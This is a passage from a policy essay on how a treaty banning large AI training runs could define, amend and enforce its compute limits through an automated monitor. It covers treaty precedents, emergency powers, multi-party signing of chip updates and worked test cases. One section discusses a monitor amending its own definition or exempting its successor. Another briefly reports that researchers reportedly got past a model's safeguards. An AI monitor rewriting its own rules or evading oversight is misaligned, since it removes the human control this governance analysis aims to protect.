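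The agency also estimates how long a state would take to turn each material into bomb components: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These times help determine how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion. A compute authority could use the time a cluster needs to reach the FLOP limit in the same way.

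The IAEA doesn't try to detect every diversion with certainty. Its inspectors commonly plan for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, and use a formula to work out how many items to measure. If a store has N items and a state would have to tamper with at least D of them to obtain a significant quantity, the required sample is

n = N(1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>)

where β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion. For example, take a store of 300 containers with 1 kilogram of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty at least eight. Inspectors need to measure 76 containers for a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one, 25 for a 50 per cent chance and 9 for a 20 per cent chance.

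The same formula shows that a compute monitor can be useful even if nearly all its alarms are false. Without one, inspectors would have to visit about 20,600 of the 100,000 sites at random for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten violators. With the classifier, they could visit only the 3,070 flagged sites and probably find all ten, though they shouldn't assume that any particular flagged site is in violation.

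The IAEA accepts some false alarms because it can investigate them. It generally sets the probability of a false alarm at about 1 per cent for each statistical test, to limit how many it has to investigate. When a measurement doesn't match a state's records, inspectors can take further samples, and the agency can ask the state for an explanation. If the explanation isn't adequate, the agency can consult the state and then seek a special inspection, which would give inspectors access to more places and information.

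People then draw a conclusion from all the evidence. For example, Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusion that the material and facilities it safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful use. For states that accept its widest checks, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, but only after finding no indications of diversion or undeclared activities.

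A compute monitor would have less time than this process often takes, especially with the largest clusters. But if it automatically halted every flagged site, even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would halt about 1,000 innocent sites in the first round of checks. Rahman and Tajdari measured three times that rate.

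## Who may change the definition

Someone must be able to change the definition if the monitor keeps halting innocent sites, developers find a way around it, or better training methods make it out of date. But whoever can change the definition controls what the monitor stops. An official could halt hundreds of lawful projects the same evening by lowering one threshold, without passing a law or sending an inspector.

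### The thirty-day power

The MIRI draft divides the power to change definitions between experts and governments. The Coalition Technical Body, the agency that runs the agreement, proposes changes to the technical definitions. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, oversees the agency. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the agency's decisions.

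Where "inaction poses a security risk", Article III also lets the agency's Director-General immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Suppose tests on approved models show that a new training method has cut the computation needed for a dangerous ability tenfold. On 1 March, the Director-General lowers the limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The lower limit stays if both governments approve, but if either refuses, the limit returns to 10<sup>24</sup> on 31 March, even though the new method still works. A developer with 1,000 H100s could then finish a run of 5×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about 15 days. A government whose companies understood the method best would have a motive to refuse.

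Suppose years of testing suggest that models trained with 3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP are safe, and the agency proposes raising the limit to that level. If one government refuses, the limit stays at 10<sup>24</sup>. People lose the benefit of better models, but the refusal doesn't allow anyone to train a dangerous one.

In both cases, deadlock leaves the old text in place. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits. Consensus does prevent a hasty vote to raise them, but a limit that governments can't agree to lower still weakens as developers learn to do more with the same computation. If methods improve threefold a year, a year of deadlock has roughly the same effect as tripling the limit.

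Deadlock is a realistic worry. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither measure includes enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

A more dangerous flaw is that the text doesn't limit the emergency power to tightening the rules. A Director-General could raise the limit to 10<sup>25</sup> on the grounds that a country under cyberattack needs a better defensive model. At 40 per cent use, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take 29 days to train a model of that size. The model would still exist when the old limit returned the next day. The power should cover only changes that make the rules stricter.

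The draft also doesn't say whether the Director-General can reissue a change on day 31, which would make the power permanent, or whether a Council member can veto the change on day one, which would make the power useless. Article III says the agency "proposes" ordinary changes, while Article XIV says it "may change" definitions, subject to a veto. If a government doesn't reply, the old definition stays in force under Article III's wording, but the new one takes effect under Article XIV's. Diplomats could settle this over a few weeks, but a monitor has to apply one version in the meantime.

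Letting a single Council member extend an emergency tightening for, say, six months could reduce the harm from deadlock. This would stop one government from immediately restoring a limit that the other thinks dangerous. It would also let one government obstruct the other's industry during that time, so the agency should have to publish its evidence first.

The earlier draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes deadlock less likely. Its fifteen-member Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected for two-year terms. If they can't reach consensus on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. A quorum is ten, so six votes could keep a new limit in place even if the United States and China both voted against it. This process would be quick, but the two leading AI powers might leave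 an agreement that overruled them.

### How other bodies change their lists

Governments have several ways of changing a technical list or limit without renegotiating the whole law or treaty:

| Procedure | Who proposes | Who decides | How long it takes | Who can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The European Commission | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects | Three months for objections, or six if either body asks | No member state |
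| Chemical Weapons Convention, simplified change | Any member state | All members by staying silent, or their conference if one objects | About a year without an objection | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | Any member state | The members by consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds vote | Six months' notice, then six months after notification | Nobody |
| UN drug scheduling, 1971 convention | A member state or the World Health Organization | Two-thirds of the 53 states on the Commission on Narcotic Drugs | 180 days after notification, plus the assessment | A state can decline some controls if it gives reasons |

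The EU procedure is a "delegated act", in which the legislature lets the Commission amend certain details of a law. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must update the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold when necessary, for instance because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. Parliament can block a change by a majority of all its members, and the Council of the EU can block one by a qualified majority of governments. If neither does, the new threshold takes effect, whereas under the MIRI draft an emergency threshold lapses if no one acts. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to make changes.

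Silence counts as approval under the Chemical Weapons Convention too, but a single objection can cause a long delay. In October 2018, after a Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such chemicals to Schedule 1, the treaty's strictest list. The treaty's executive council recommended the change in January 2019. Russia objected and proposed its own list, so the decision went to the conference of all members, which adopted both proposals in November 2019. The additions took effect in June 2020, twenty months after the first proposal.

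The delay in listing Novichoks did limited harm because the treaty's general-purpose criterion already covered them. A ban that relies on an automated monitor lacks that protection if the monitor can apply only the list.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the best precedent for tightening a limit repeatedly. In 1987, its members agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 they decided to phase these CFCs out by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought the date forward to 1996. Scientific panels review the evidence at least every four years, and an adjustment to the limits binds every member without a new round of ratification. If members can't reach consensus, an adjustment needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries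 voting.

Adjustments apply only to chemicals the Montreal Protocol already covers. Adding HFCs in 2016 took a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A compute treaty could use the same division. Lowering the FLOP limit would be an adjustment, but adding a limit on inference would need fresh consent, since some governments might never have accepted one.

Drug scheduling gives experts a formal role but leaves the decision to governments. The World Health Organization assesses a substance, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs then votes. In January 2019, the WHO recommended removing cannabis from the most restrictive category of an older treaty. Such a change needs only a simple majority, and the Commission approved it in December 2020 by 27 votes to 25. So an expert assessment doesn't prevent a close political vote, even on a change that loosens control.

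The opt-out in the 1971 convention would be a bad model for AI. A country that refused to control a new sedative would mainly affect its own citizens and its neighbours, but a country that refused a lower FLOP limit would give developers everywhere a reason to move their training there.

All of these procedures take months at best. If the computation needed for some ability falls tenfold in a year, it falls about threefold in six months, so a treaty that used only these procedures would often enforce an outdated limit. The MIRI draft's review conferences are slower still, since they are held every three years. At the historical rate of threefold a year, the computation needed for the same ability would fall 27-fold between conferences.

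More frequent reporting would help. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that developers file quarterly disclosures on how far they have automated AI research, and report any material change within four business days. That proposal is for companies that are allowed to keep developing advanced AI. Under a ban, the equivalent would be quarterly test results for permitted models, which could prompt a vote without waiting for a conference.

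### A definition that ended with a government

Executive Order 14110 had a simpler updating procedure than any of these. It required the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, without a vote in Congress. Its own threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations applied only until the Secretary set those conditions. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

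If a president creates the definition by signature, the next president can revoke it the same way. A treaty is harder to abolish, but under the MIRI draft a new American or Chinese government could still refuse every proposal to tighten the limits.

A monitor also has to stop when its legal authority ends. If it had been enforcing the order's definition, someone would have had to withdraw that definition on the day the order was revoked, or the software would have kept flagging companies under a rule that no longer existed. Protection against tampering could make the definition harder to withdraw.

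One safeguard might be to keep the monitor running by default and require the same vote to switch it off as to repeal the definition. This might work better than a signed certificate that the authority had to renew every month for the monitor to act, because a government could end the ban just by failing to renew it.

### Translating the text for the monitor

A monitor enforces a working criterion, made up of code, numerical settings and perhaps a language model with written instructions, rather than the treaty text itself. When governments amend the text, somebody has to change the criterion to match. The two can also diverge without an amendment, for instance if an engineer fixes a bug in how the monitor counts operations.

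The text should have legal priority over the code, so a run that the code wrongly stops should resume. But in practice the code's result stands until a person notices that it differs from the text, so somebody other than the programmers should approve the translation into code. Lawyers could check that it matches the text, engineers could check that it works, and officials from rival governments could check that neither group has favoured one side.

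The authority also needs to test each new version of the definition. It could keep a set of cases on which officials already agree and run the new version on all of them. If an amendment only lowered the FLOP limit, the verdict on a hospital's small imaging model should stay the same. The authority could then run the new version alongside the old one for a week, without letting the new version stop anything. If the two gave different verdicts on 40 sites out of 100,000, officials could examine all 40.

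Skipping these steps can cause widespread failures. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its customers' computers, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. A bug in the company's checking software had let the file through. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. A compute authority should therefore send an update to a few sites first and keep the previous version ready. Reverting to an earlier version should also require authorisation, because an attacker could otherwise restore one with a known weakness.

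If testing takes two weeks, a thirty-day emergency change has little more than two weeks left when it reaches the monitor. Engineers could avoid this delay for numerical limits by testing the monitor in advance at 10<sup>24</sup>, 5×10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so that an official only had to select a setting. They couldn't do the same for a new definition of restricted research, because it would need new instructions for a language model. It would be safer to have human inspectors apply the new definition and leave the monitor unchanged until the tests were complete.

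Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify, report and audit. Developers could reasonably demand that the monitor be open to the same checks. The authority could publish each version of the rules, the date it took effect and the results of the tests.

### Who signs an update

If the monitor runs on the chips themselves, whoever can update its software has power over everybody's computing. The MIRI draft allows for chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. Scher and colleagues think it might take two to five more years to develop chip-based controls that a competent government couldn't secretly defeat.

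Some proposals for hardware-enabled guarantees, which build compliance checks into AI chips, would require several parties to approve each update. Every party holds a secret cryptographic key, and the chip accepts new rules only if enough of them have signed. If an update needs k signatures from n parties, then n − k + 1 refusals can block it, and an attacker needs k keys to forge one:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that block an update | Keys needed to forge one |
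|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |

Requiring more signatures makes abuse harder but deadlock more likely. The authority could partly avoid this trade-off by requiring fewer signatures to tighten the rules than to loosen them. A chip could enforce this for a FLOP limit, because a lower number is always stricter. It couldn't do so for a rewritten definition of "training run", which might add some activities and remove others.

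A signature shows only that a government approved a particular file. Each government would need to inspect the source code, confirm that it produces that file and run its own tests. Even these checks wouldn't establish how a neural network in the file would treat an unusual case.

Another approach is to build the definition into hardware, where nobody can easily change it. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years during which factories would make only "inference-only" chips. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus article by two of the proposal's co-authors, explains that these chips could run existing models efficiently but would be impractical for training new ones. No vote or stolen key could easily turn such a chip into a good training chip. But if the designers set the limit in the wrong place, governments would have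 to replace the hardware to correct it. To end the pause, factories would have to start making training chips again, which would at least be slow and conspicuous.

### Whether the monitor may amend its own definition

The monitor would often be the first to detect that a definition had stopped working. It might find a dozen clusters using the same new trick to stay under the limit, months before a diplomatic conference could discuss it. A capable AI might also understand the trick better than the officials voting on it. If AI systems were speeding up AI research elsewhere, even a short human procedure might be too slow. These are good reasons to let the monitor help change the definition, but the case against letting it make changes alone is stronger.

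The main danger is that the definition drifts gradually. Suppose the monitor can lower the FLOP limit whenever developers cluster just below it, and does so by 5 per cent every month. After five years, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would have fallen to about 4.6×10<sup>22</sup>, though no single change looked important and nobody had voted for the total reduction. The limit could instead drift upwards if engineers trained the monitor on complaints, because the companies it stopped would complain more than the public it protected. Reinterpreting a word in the definition could also change what is prohibited without changing the text.

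Goertzel wanted to restrict even an AI he expected to be more intelligent than people. His AI Nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its built-in goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would also avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.

These restrictions leave a lot to the Nanny's judgement. It could keep the wording of its goal to prevent threatening technologies while changing which technologies counted as threats. The majority's protection depends on the Nanny's own prediction of what people would think.

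Accuracy wouldn't settle who may change the definition either. Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde, two computer scientists at Anglia Ruskin University, distinguish which decisions people may hand to an AI from whether they can control it. A reliable system can still raise an ethical problem if it effectively makes a grave decision without meaningful human review, according to The Brighter Side News' *Scientists release new ‘four as’ framework to tackle key ethical challenges*. Governments may agree. War on the Rocks reports that the Chinese account of the September 2026 summit affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control".

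Upgrading the monitor creates a conflict of interest. A better monitor might need a training run above the limit, and a sufficiently capable one could be a system the ban forbids. If the monitor could amend the definition, it could exempt its successor. People should therefore approve its retraining separately, either under the limits that apply to everyone else or under a published exemption.

A monitor built on a language model has to interpret its instructions when it meets a new case, but the authority can still control what the monitor does with that interpretation. The monitor could report the gap, draft an amendment and estimate which sites it would affect, while continuing to apply the old criterion. A human panel would then adopt or reject the draft. If governments wanted faster reactions, they could let the monitor move a limit within a narrow range, such as 5×10<sup>23</sup> to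 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Every change would be public, and moving the limit outside that range would require a vote.

### Capture, emergencies and appeals

If people keep the power to change the definition, the regulator can still be captured, meaning that it serves a particular interest instead of the public. Under the MIRI draft, the two Council members appoint the Director-General and fund the agency's regular budget. A company that wanted to prevent a tighter limit would only have to persuade one of them to veto it.

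Companies could also lobby for limits that are too strict. The draft lets people keep using existing models, so a company that already has the best one might benefit from a rule that stops others from training a rival. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries that both the AI industry and groups opposed to AI could pressure a licensing body. He concludes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that licensing would be "too deep a concentration of power".

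In June 2026, the US government used emergency power without a settled procedure. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 did not return for 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the order followed a day of hurried discussions after Amazon researchers reportedly got past the models' safeguards. Anthropic said that the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

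Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive can penalise AI companies without a specific statute, fixed thresholds or published reasons. It adds that the executive might use that power against a company whose models it considered politically biased.

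Rasser, by contrast, argues from the same events that refusing to create a proper institution doesn't prevent capture, because without one, unverified corporate claims already determine what the government does. He wants a security review agency with emergency powers set out in law and safeguards against capture. His argument is persuasive because governments will act in an emergency whether or not a procedure exists. But a written emergency power still needs more than the MIRI draft provides. The draft limits how long a change lasts, but it doesn't require the Director-General to publish evidence, hear the affected developers or explain why an ordinary change would be too slow.

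Expiry dates suit emergency changes because someone has to defend the change again to renew it. They suit the underlying ban less well because a government could end it by delaying the renewal. To avoid this, the ban could have a fixed review date but continue unless governments vote to change it. The authority should also refuse to renew an emergency change on the same evidence, or a series of thirty-day measures could last for years.

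Developers also need a way to challenge the definition, since only states can use the MIRI draft's dispute procedure. The EU AI Act offers a limited precedent. The Commission can designate an AI model as posing systemic risk, and after six months the developer can request a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. Six months is too long to wait when automated enforcement has halted a project. Under a ban, a quick appeal could decide whether the halted run can resume, and a slower one could consider whether the clause is too broad.

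Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a way to make capture harder, though for a different kind of text. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would select the "constitutions", or governing principles, that AI models must follow if their makers want federal contracts. Members would serve for two years. A government body of experts could recall them and suggest amendments when AI abilities changed, but the citizens would decide. Lobbyists would find it harder to cultivate such a council in advance. But the experts would keep much of the influence, because they would help prepare the members' training and choose which problems to bring to them.

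### States without a vote

Amendments to the MIRI draft bind every member state, but only the Executive Council can adopt them. Other states can recommend changes and attend the review conferences, and the Council can invite some of them to join its discussions without a vote. The Council also decides whether to expand its own membership, so the United States and China could keep control for as long as they both wanted it.

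Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because it can respond quickly, and because no agreement would work without both countries. They expect it might expand to include other states with significant power over AI. These reasons are practical, but Kenya and Brazil would still have no say in a rule that could close their laboratories. Leaving would be a poor alternative, since the draft sets a presumption against selling AI chips to states outside the agreement and allows members to use force against a state that tries to develop superintelligence.

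Many of these states also have a lot at stake. African and other developing countries mostly use advanced models made elsewhere, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs, according to Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026). In September 2026, more than 30 countries backed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for AI to remain under human control and for states to work through the UN. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* describes the declaration and recommends aviation as a model for AI governance. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all member states disapproves. A state that can't comply with a standard can give notice and depart from it. Letting a majority of states block a change would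 suit a compute treaty, but letting individual states depart from the standard would give developers a refuge, as an opt-out would.

Countries outside the Council also have some leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr's argument that India, Japan, Brazil, the EU's members and others could make access to their combined markets depend on safety requirements. Before joining a ban, these countries could demand a vote on its definition.

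The Montreal Protocol suggests requiring two separate majorities for lasting changes to the definition, one among the states that make or host most AI chips and one among all other states. Neither group could then rewrite the definition alone. The Council could keep the power to tighten limits in an emergency. Because either group could block a tighter limit, the emergency change would have to last long enough for both to vote.

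## Trying a draft definition on hard cases

Clauses of a ban that look sensible individually can contradict each other or leave a gap when applied to the same project. Drafters can find many of these problems by working through specific projects by hand before software enforces the text.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is only an illustration. Most of its numbers, and some of its wording, come from the MIRI draft.

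1. Compute limit: Nobody may carry out a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or one above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on a model that existed before the ban. A training run is any process that optimises the parameters of a neural network, by gradients or any other search method. It includes a large search over training settings.
2. Whitelist: A training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP may use only methods on the whitelist.
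3. Tests: Testers examine checkpoints from every training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A run fails if any score reaches the limit for that test.
4. Exemption: The compute limit doesn't apply to a narrow model that takes up to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. A narrow model starts from random values or from another narrow model, learns from data without human language or computer code (apart from a fixed list of labels), produces one declared type of scientific or medical data, and doesn't choose actions.
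5. Presumption: A human panel presumes that anyone who breaks the compute limit is trying to build a superintelligence, unless the developer shows otherwise.
6. Pause: The monitor saves a checkpoint and pauses any run that breaks the compute limit, uses an unlisted method or fails a test. The run resumes only if the panel approves it in writing.

Eight projects test this wording:

- A protein model takes 1.05×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, on protein sequences alone.
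- A climate simulation takes 3×10<sup>24</sup> operations on a supercomputer and trains nothing.
- A general language model takes 9×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, using methods two years newer than the ban.
- A hospital group uses 2×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to adapt a pre-ban frontier model to medical notes.
- A self-driving model takes 2×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train on road video.
- Copies of a pre-ban model look for better ways to train AI. They use 5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of inference and train nothing.
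- A system with no neural network and no gradient descent evolves computer programs until they can do many kinds of task. This takes 3×10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- Researchers at one university train 200 versions of a small model at 6×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP each, or 1.2×10<sup>24</sup> in total.

Suppose the drafters want to stop the language model, the automated AI research and the evolved programs, and allow the other five projects. They worry about the language model because, if methods improve threefold a year, matching it using the methods available when the ban began would take 8.1×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. So that any errors come from the wording, assume also that the monitor counts correctly and can read all the code and data, that no test score reaches its limit, and that nobody has asked the panel for approval.

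| Project | Compute limit | Whitelist | Tests | Exemption | Presumption | Pause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | Over | Passes | Passes | Applies | None | No | Correct |
| Climate simulation | Not training | Doesn't apply | None | Not needed | None | No | Correct |
| Language model, newer methods | Under | Unclear | Passes | Fails: uses language | None | Unclear | Undecidable |
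| Medical adaptation | Over the limit for older models | Passes | Passes | Fails: began as a general model | Applies | Yes | False positive |
| Self-driving model | Over | Passes | Passes | Fails: chooses actions | Applies | Yes | False positive |
| AI research by inference | Not training | Doesn't apply | None | Not needed | None | No | False negative |
| Evolved programs | Not a neural network | Doesn't apply | None | Not needed | None | No | False negative |
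| 200 university runs | Over if they are one search | Passes, if it applies | Passes, if they apply | Fails: several models | Unclear | Unclear | Undecidable |

The clause correctly classifies only two of the eight projects. The two false positives are fairly mild, because the panel could approve either run within days. The false negatives are worse, because the monitor would never refer those projects to anyone.

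### Where the clauses conflict

The medical adaptation breaks the limit for older models, and the exemption doesn't cover it because the hospital group started from a general model. Scher and colleagues' text is less consistent. It bans post-training runs above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but it also lets the technical agency presume approval for medical training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Both provisions cover the hospital group's run, and the paragraph on exceptions doesn't mention the lower limit for post-training.

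As He and colleagues note, legal systems often resolve such conflicts with a hierarchy, such as American federal law overriding state law. A ban could do the same with one sentence stating that an exception lifts only the limits it names. Under that rule the hospital group would need a new exception, but that requirement would be clear.

The result would also depend on how the monitor counted computation. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of existing models, estimates that the larger of two models took 4.6×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The estimate relies on the share of chip capacity in use at each stage, which the developers measured while training the smaller model. If they had assumed 30 per cent use throughout, their total would have been 2.2 times lower. The same difference would reduce the hospital group's total from 2×10<sup>23</sup> to 9.1×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which would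 be legal.

The new language model is 10 per cent below the compute limit, so whether it is allowed depends on whether the whitelist's entries are exact enough to exclude the newer methods. The whitelist is a separate document, so nobody can work out the result from the clause alone. Drafters should supply such documents with the text. Scher and colleagues leave several of theirs to later annexes, including one with a more precise definition of an AI chip.

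It is unclear whether the university's 200 runs count as one "large search over training settings", a phrase similar to one in the MIRI draft. If they do, their total is over the limit and the monitor pauses them, but if they are separate experiments, each is too small even for the whitelist to apply. The definition doesn't specify whether sharing a researcher, code or a purpose makes runs part of the same search.

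The 200 runs would get the maximum ambiguity score from Dong and colleagues if raters split evenly between these readings, or if no rater could decide. The researchers show how to separate these two causes, which have different remedies. They cite earlier work in which more context helped with individual uncertainty, while discussion helped with disagreement between people. If the raters are all unsure about the 200 runs, the drafters should define what counts as a search. If officials from two governments are each certain of opposite readings, the governments probably need to negotiate.

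Choosing a monitor that usually agrees with officials could hide this disagreement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* warns that selecting an AI judge for its agreement with a human panel builds the majority's reading into the judge. It is better to send the university's case to people and publish their reasons, so that others can criticise the decision, appeal against it or explain why a later case is different, as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* recommends. If the decision also binds later panels, the next university will know how the definition applies to it.

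### Counting every computation

Both false negatives arise because the compute limit covers only the training of neural networks. The MIRI draft has a related gap for older models. Its article on reviews lets the technical agency test models that came from declared training within the limits. The commentary expresses the hope that reviews will reveal new prompting methods that make an old AI perform much better, but the article's wording doesn't cover models trained before the agreement.

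A ban on certain kinds of research might cover the automated AI research instead, but someone would have to define which research is banned. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban, takes no position on what the ban should cover.

Suppose the drafters replace the general compute limit with this sentence: "No organisation may use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations a year on computing of any kind." They keep the lower limit for adapting older models and leave the other clauses unchanged, except that the monitor can now pause any computation. Assume that each organisation does no other computing that year.

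| Project | New compute limit | Presumption | Pause | Verdict before | Verdict now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | Over, but exempt | None | No | Correct | Correct |
| Climate simulation | Over | Applies | Yes | Correct | False positive |
| Language model, newer methods | Under | None | Unclear | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Medical adaptation | Over the limit for older models | Applies | Yes | False positive | False positive |
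| Self-driving model | Over | Applies | Yes | False positive | False positive |
| AI research by inference | Over | Applies | Yes | False negative | Correct |
| Evolved programs | Over | Applies | Yes | False negative | Correct |
| 200 university runs | Over | Applies | Yes | Undecidable | False positive |

The new wording removes both false negatives, but it stops the climate simulation and the university's experiments. The panel would also have to presume that the climate centre was trying to build a superintelligence until the centre showed otherwise.

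The table makes the change look better than it is because none of the eight projects is an ordinary chatbot. Eighty H100s at 40 per cent use perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year, so the limit would affect any organisation that ran more than about 80 of them at that rate all year. It would shut down most popular chatbots, which the MIRI draft is meant to let people keep using.

A smaller change would extend the original limit to any code or data that an automated search selects. That would cover the evolved programs but not chatbots. However, it wouldn't stop the automated AI research, and some weather forecasting would need an exemption.

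### Finding more cases

Drafters will miss some important cases if they rely on their own imagination. Dong and colleagues generated cases by giving a language model two versions of a policy and asking it for situations that would comply with one and violate the other. An ordinary chatbot is such a case for the two compute limits.

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) describes a related method. The researchers had language models translate ten legal provisions into formal rules, then looked for situations in which the translations gave different answers and selected 148 representative edge cases. One provision concerned contract terms that the parties had not individually negotiated. GLM-5.1 and Kimi treated a test that only creates a default as if it were the full definition. A monitor that made the same mistake with the presumption about superintelligence would leave the developer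 no way to rebut it. However, comparing translations can't reveal an error that all of them share.

Once officials agree on the answers, they can use the cases to test the monitor. The illustrative clause contains a chain of exceptions. It bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but exempts narrow models, unless their runs exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) found that language models can apply such chains wrongly and consistently. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented law on spacecraft certification. The researchers repeated the seven questions it had missed ten times each, and the model got none of the 70 right. More detailed instructions reduced the number of wrongly rejected applicants from seven to four, but the model then wrongly accepted 20 others. By April, most of the original failures had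 disappeared, although the model's name hadn't changed.

Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which sells an alternative in which a language model helps write the rules and conventional software applies them. That is a reason for caution about their comparisons, but the design suits a compute ban because the software will apply a chain of exceptions the same way every time. People still have to decide whether 200 experiments are one search.

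### A reviewer's checklist

Someone reviewing a draft can ask whether it meets five requirements. The illustrative clause fails most of them.

- Each term is observable. The reviewer should be able to name the record or measurement that shows whether the term applies. Asking a language model to decide is a poor substitute. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models checked the same 5,000 answers against OpenAI's written rules for its AI systems. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of them and o3 flagged 35.5 per cent.
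- Each count is reproducible. Two teams with the same logs should reach the same total, so the text needs formulas and worked examples. The European Commission (2025) sets out a hardware-based and an architecture-based method in an annex to its guidelines. One of its examples, according to PPC Land, is a model that took 370,000 hours on H100s, or 6.5×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That implies that the chips ran at about half their peak speed. A monitor that assumed full speed would get 1.3×10<sup>24</sup> and stop the run.
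- Each exemption is checkable before the run starts, from the code and data alone. The EU can rely on people to judge how broad a model's abilities are, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. An exemption that needs one should name who decides and by when.
- Each error rate is stated. The draft should give the rates of false positives and false negatives, with the number and type of cases behind them. Eight cases are far too few. Even if a clause got all eight right, and they were a random sample, its true error rate could be as high as 31 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Hand-picked cases can reveal faults but can't measure how common they are.
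- Each change is attributable. Every version should have a date, the names of the people who approved it and a list of the cases whose results changed. For the switch to counting every computation, that list would include the climate simulation, the automated AI research, the evolved programs and the university's experiments. Whoever approved the switch would then have to explain why stopping two of them was worth stopping the other two.
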